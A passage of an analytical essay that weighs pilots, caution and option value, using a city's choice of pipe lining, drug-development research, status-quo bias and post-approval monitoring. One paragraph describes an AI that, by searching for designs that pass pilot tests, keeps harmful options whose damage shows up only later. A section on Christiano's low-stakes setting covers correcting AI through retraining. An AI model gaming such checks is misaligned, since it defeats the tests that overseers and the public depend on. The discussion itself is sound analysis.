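| Lining is harmful and the pilot misses it | −200 | −203.8 |

The expected gain from running the pilot, compared with lining everything now, is

$$0.7p \times 190 - 0.3p \times 3.8 - (1-p)\times 3.8 \approx 135.7p - 3.8$$

This is positive when $p$ is above about 2.8%. The city can also refuse the lining and keep using phosphate, which counts as zero.

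| Chance of harm | Line everything now | Pilot first | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +17.8 | +15.4 | 0 |
| 5% | +9.0 | +12.0 | 0 |
| 10% | −2.0 | +7.8 | 0 |
| 20% | −24.0 | −0.7 | 0 |

The city should refuse the lining if $p$ is above 9.1% without a pilot, but only if it is above 19% with one. So besides being a safety measure, the pilot lets the city try an option it would otherwise have to turn down. The city doesn't need to know $p$ precisely, because it should want the pilot if it thinks $p$ is anywhere between 3% and 19%.

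The calculation counts the \$3.8 million as a permanent loss. However, if the lining lasts ten years from whenever the city installs it, the pilot only delays the savings. At an interest rate of 3%, the pilot would then be worth running even if $p$ were below 1%.

But if the harm appears only after five years, a two-year pilot would miss it and still cost \$3.8 million. A six-year pilot that detected 70% of such harms would be the best choice only if $p$ were between about 8% and 11%. A nine-year pilot, long enough to detect leaching that starts in the eighth year, would never be the best choice, because it would use up almost all the savings.

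### What pilots miss

The city can partly guard against late harm by continuing to test the water in the pilot streets after it lines the rest. The pilot linings will always be two years older than the others, so if leaching starts in the eighth year, the city will find it there first and have two years to replace the other linings. This works only if somebody is still testing the water by then, and for the right chemical.

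Rare harm is as hard to find in a pilot as in any other trial. If the lining gave cancer to 1 resident in 10,000, a pilot that served 50,000 people would cause about five extra cases, which nobody would notice.

Some harm appears only at full scale. If the city had first tried phosphate in one small district, the extra phosphate in the river would probably have been too little to feed much algae. Similarly, if water from lined and unlined pipes mixes before it reaches people's taps, a lining that would add 60 micrograms of solvent per litre at full scale might add only 3 in a pilot, which is below the American limit of 5 for the solvent in the New England pipes.

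A small trial is also useless if the option can't be confined to it. An engineered microbe released into 5% of the pipes would soon be in all of them. Similarly, someone who published a way to break a cipher couldn't limit it to 5% of the world or take it back.

Pilots could also become less reliable if an AI designs linings to pass them. Suppose $p$ is 5%. A clean two-year pilot lowers it to about 1.6%, because 70% of harmful linings would have failed. But if the AI has results from many pilots and searches for designs that pass, it will discard the linings that leach early and keep those that leach late, along with the harmless ones. Selecting for a clean two-year result is enough to cause this, even if the AI doesn't intend it.

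An AI can also propose many options at once. If the city tests twenty of its linings at the same time, each on 5% of the pipes, everyone is served by pipes with an untested lining. If each lining independently has a 5% chance of being harmful, there is a 64% chance that at least one is.

### Keeping every decision small

In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano defines a setting in which trial and error would be enough. He calls a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions and only about its average behavior over a long time. If the AI starts behaving badly in such a situation, its developers collect new data and retrain it before anything irreversible happens.

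Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can cost, $k$ the number of decisions the AI makes before its developers can retrain it on the results, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The goal is for the total shortfall, compared with an AI that does what people want, to grow no faster than

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

Suppose a coding agent can do at most \$100 of damage per decision, and its developers can correct it after ten decisions. Over a million decisions, ignoring constants, the limit on total damage is \$1 million, or \$1 per decision. If correcting the agent takes a thousand decisions, the limit is \$100 per decision, the same as if every decision did the maximum damage.

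For the lining, $\rho$ is \$220 million, the difference between saving \$20 million and losing \$200 million. If the city approves one option a month and finds out about leaching after eight years, $k$ is 96 and $\rho k$ is about \$21 billion. The city can lower $\rho$ by lining one street at a time, but it can lower $k$ only by finding a faster test, such as soaking samples in hot water to age them. Software developers have an easier time because they can build systems like the filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

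Christiano argues that ordinary retraining would probably achieve the goal if the AI's score were correct, though nobody has proved this for neural networks. That condition is hard to meet here, because the score leaves out hidden side effects. He also points out that low-stakes decisions can still add up to disaster if people can't understand what the AI is doing. For example, a city that approves a slightly cheaper material every month, each with a little contamination that nobody measures, could ruin its water without any single decision seeming risky.

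### What cautious companies leave out

Refusing an unfamiliar option has a downside too, but it is hard to see because nobody finds out what the option would have done. Drug development offers a rough way to estimate it.

*Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, by Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou, measures how new a drug candidate is by comparing its molecule with those of earlier candidates. The similarity score for two molecules is the number of chemical fragments they share divided by the number that appear in either one. A drug is novel if it scores low against even its closest predecessor. Mevacor, the first statin on the American market, scored at most 0.25 against any earlier candidate. Zocor, a later statin, scored 0.82 against Mevacor. The measure isn't perfect, since similar molecules can do different things. Thalidomide, for example, contains two mirror-image molecules, one a safe sedative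 and the other a cause of birth defects.

An increase in novelty of one standard deviation was associated with a 24% lower chance of approval, but also with patents worth about 10% more, judging by the company's share price movements. In a 2019 draft of *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, the same researchers found that approved novel drugs earned more and that French assessors were more likely to rate them as improvements on existing treatments.

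The 2019 draft also reports that among drugs that reached the last stage of human trials, novel ones were about as likely to gain approval as the others, probably because earlier trials had already removed the weak ones. If so, companies don't need to reject a drug for being novel, because they learn much more from testing it than from its novelty.

Companies seem to avoid novel drugs. When the US government extended prescription coverage for older people, some companies could expect a lot of extra money. They then developed more novel drugs, including drugs for children, but didn't increase the number of close copies of existing ones. Companies that already had plenty of cash didn't change much. Krieger and colleagues conclude that companies had been passing over good but risky drugs because they feared running short of money if the drugs failed.

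This is good evidence that people whose own budgets are at risk turn down unfamiliar options that are worth trying. It is weaker evidence about whether those options are safe. Investors can't account for a harm that nobody has discovered when they value a patent, so a drug with a valuable patent may still be dangerous.

Refusing an option also means losing what people would have learned if it had failed. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) linked each drug to later drugs with similar molecules. Drugs that regulators had not approved, including some still in development, led to successors that together earned over \$16 billion a year, compared with about \$10 billion for the successors of approved drugs. One drug for uterine fibroids never reached the market because of safety concerns in its trial, but it inspired five others, including one that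 is now on the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines. Novel drugs had more successors than familiar ones, a real-world example of the option value argument. But most of the successors' earnings can go to competitors, so a company that counts only its own profits will run too few trials.

### Blame and the status quo

Officials have their own reasons to refuse. Viscusi and Zeckhauser describe a survey that asked 91 American judges to imagine running a drug company. An old drug was known to kill 1 patient in 100,000. A new one worked just as well, with a best estimate of 1 death in 150,000, though the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 1 in 50,000. Most judges (57%) chose the old drug, mainly because they expected more legal trouble if a patient died from the uncertain one. FDA officials gave a similar reason in a training course, saying they didn't want to be responsible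 for the next thalidomide.

A patient who wants to survive should see it differently. When Zeckhauser's wife had advanced breast cancer, her doctors were reluctant to recommend a bone marrow transplant because the procedure killed 4% of patients. When pressed for a number, they guessed that it would raise her chance of survival by 10 percentage points. After subtracting the 4% risk, the net gain was 6 points, so she had the transplant, and she recovered.

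*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to notice when people prefer something only because they already have it. It cites a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with reliable service and some with much worse service at lower rates. In each group, about 60% preferred the combination of reliability and rates they already had, and fewer than 6% chose the other group's.

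Their test applies to anything that can go up or down. If somebody thinks raising it would be bad, the next question is whether lowering it would be good. If they think both would be bad, they should explain why the present level is the best one. For example, an engineer who objects to any change in the phosphate dose should have a reason why this dose is better than a slightly higher or lower one.

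An objector can have good reasons to keep the current level. Switching might be too expensive or disruptive, or past adjustments might already have reached the best level. An objector can also point to the risk of unexpected results, but Bostrom and Ord reply that these can be good as well as bad. Uncertainty favours keeping things as they are only if the expected losses from a change outweigh the expected gains.

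That reply is right, but it helps the case for the lining less than it might seem to. The lining can save at most \$20 million, while the harm could cost ten times as much. The test is also hard to apply to a lining, because there can't be less lining than none. Bostrom and Ord themselves say that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, and Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that it is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

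A better test for the city is to imagine that it has neither phosphate nor the lining and must choose one today. It might still reasonably prefer phosphate, because other cities' decades of use provide evidence about it. If the only remaining reason is that officials don't risk their jobs by using phosphate, the city should run the pilot.

### Watching after approval

Another argument against caution is that some harms show up only when people use a product. Slate Star Codex's *Postmarketing Surveillance Is Good And Normal* gives the example of nefazodone, an antidepressant that causes about one case of liver failure for every 300,000 patients who take it for a year. A typical trial has about 500 patients, so it would have to run for 600 years to produce one case on average. Other drugs harm only people without a gall bladder or people with a particular ancestry, and nobody can test every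 such group in advance.

It therefore makes sense to use trials to find common harms before approval and monitoring to find rare ones afterwards. On this view, the fact that a third of new drugs later had safety events mostly shows that the monitoring works, and only three of those drugs left the market. One worry, raised on Slate Star Codex, is that a failure rate this low means regulators are turning away many good drugs. Viscusi and Zeckhauser think a regulator that rarely has to withdraw a drug is almost certainly too strict.

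The withdrawal rate alone can't show that. The right rate depends on how many people the rejected drugs would have helped, and Slate Star Codex acknowledges that counting safety events means little without this comparison. One commenter pointed out that a study the blog cites to argue that the FDA is too cautious recommends taking more risk with deadly diseases, not with every drug.

Monitoring also helps only if somebody acts on the results. Viscusi and Zeckhauser point out that agencies don't like to admit mistakes and that patients want to keep the drugs they are used to. They cite the diabetes drug Avandia, which stayed on sale in the United States after researchers had linked it to heart attacks and European regulators had removed it from the market. The example is now less clear-cut, because a new analysis of a large trial found no clear increase in heart attacks, and the FDA then lifted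 most of its restrictions in 2013.

Medicine suits this arrangement unusually well because a doctor can stop prescribing a drug immediately, and researchers can compare patients who take it with patients who don't. A city would need years to replace its linings, and everyone would keep drinking the water in the meantime.

### Which mistakes can be undone

The main reply to all this is that a city can reverse its refusal of the lining next year but can't undo poisoning its residents. Economists have a version of option value for this case too. According to Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that the case for postponing an irreversible step is stronger if better information will arrive with time whatever we do.

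This differs from the argument for trying uncertain drugs because the information comes from a different source. Option value favours a trial when people can learn only by trying something, and waiting when they will learn anyway. The city would learn a lot by waiting if other cities were already using the lining, as Olson's finding about drugs used abroad suggests.

Suppose another city is about to run the same two-year pilot. Waiting for its results would cost the first city \$4 million in lost savings instead of \$3.8 million, but would expose none of its own residents. Waiting would be better than lining everything now if $p$ were above 2.8%, the same threshold as before. But every city can make this calculation, and if they all wait, nobody runs the pilot. A government could solve this by paying one city to run it.

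Refusal isn't always reversible either. The OECD notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that delaying, like acting, can cause irreversible losses. The cancer drug Eloxatin reached American patients in 2002, after at least 29 other countries had approved it, and some patients had died before it arrived. The city is in a better position because it has phosphate. If phosphate keeps lead out of the water nearly as well as the lining would, a two-year delay costs little besides money. If the city had no other way to control corrosion, children would be drinking lead during those two years, and a longer pilot could do more harm than it prevented.

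The same disagreement exists about advanced AI as a whole. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of his models, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, according to his abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). These models are based on the interests of existing people. Someone who also considers future generations would accept a longer delay, because it would do those generations little harm compared with a catastrophe that prevented them from ever living.
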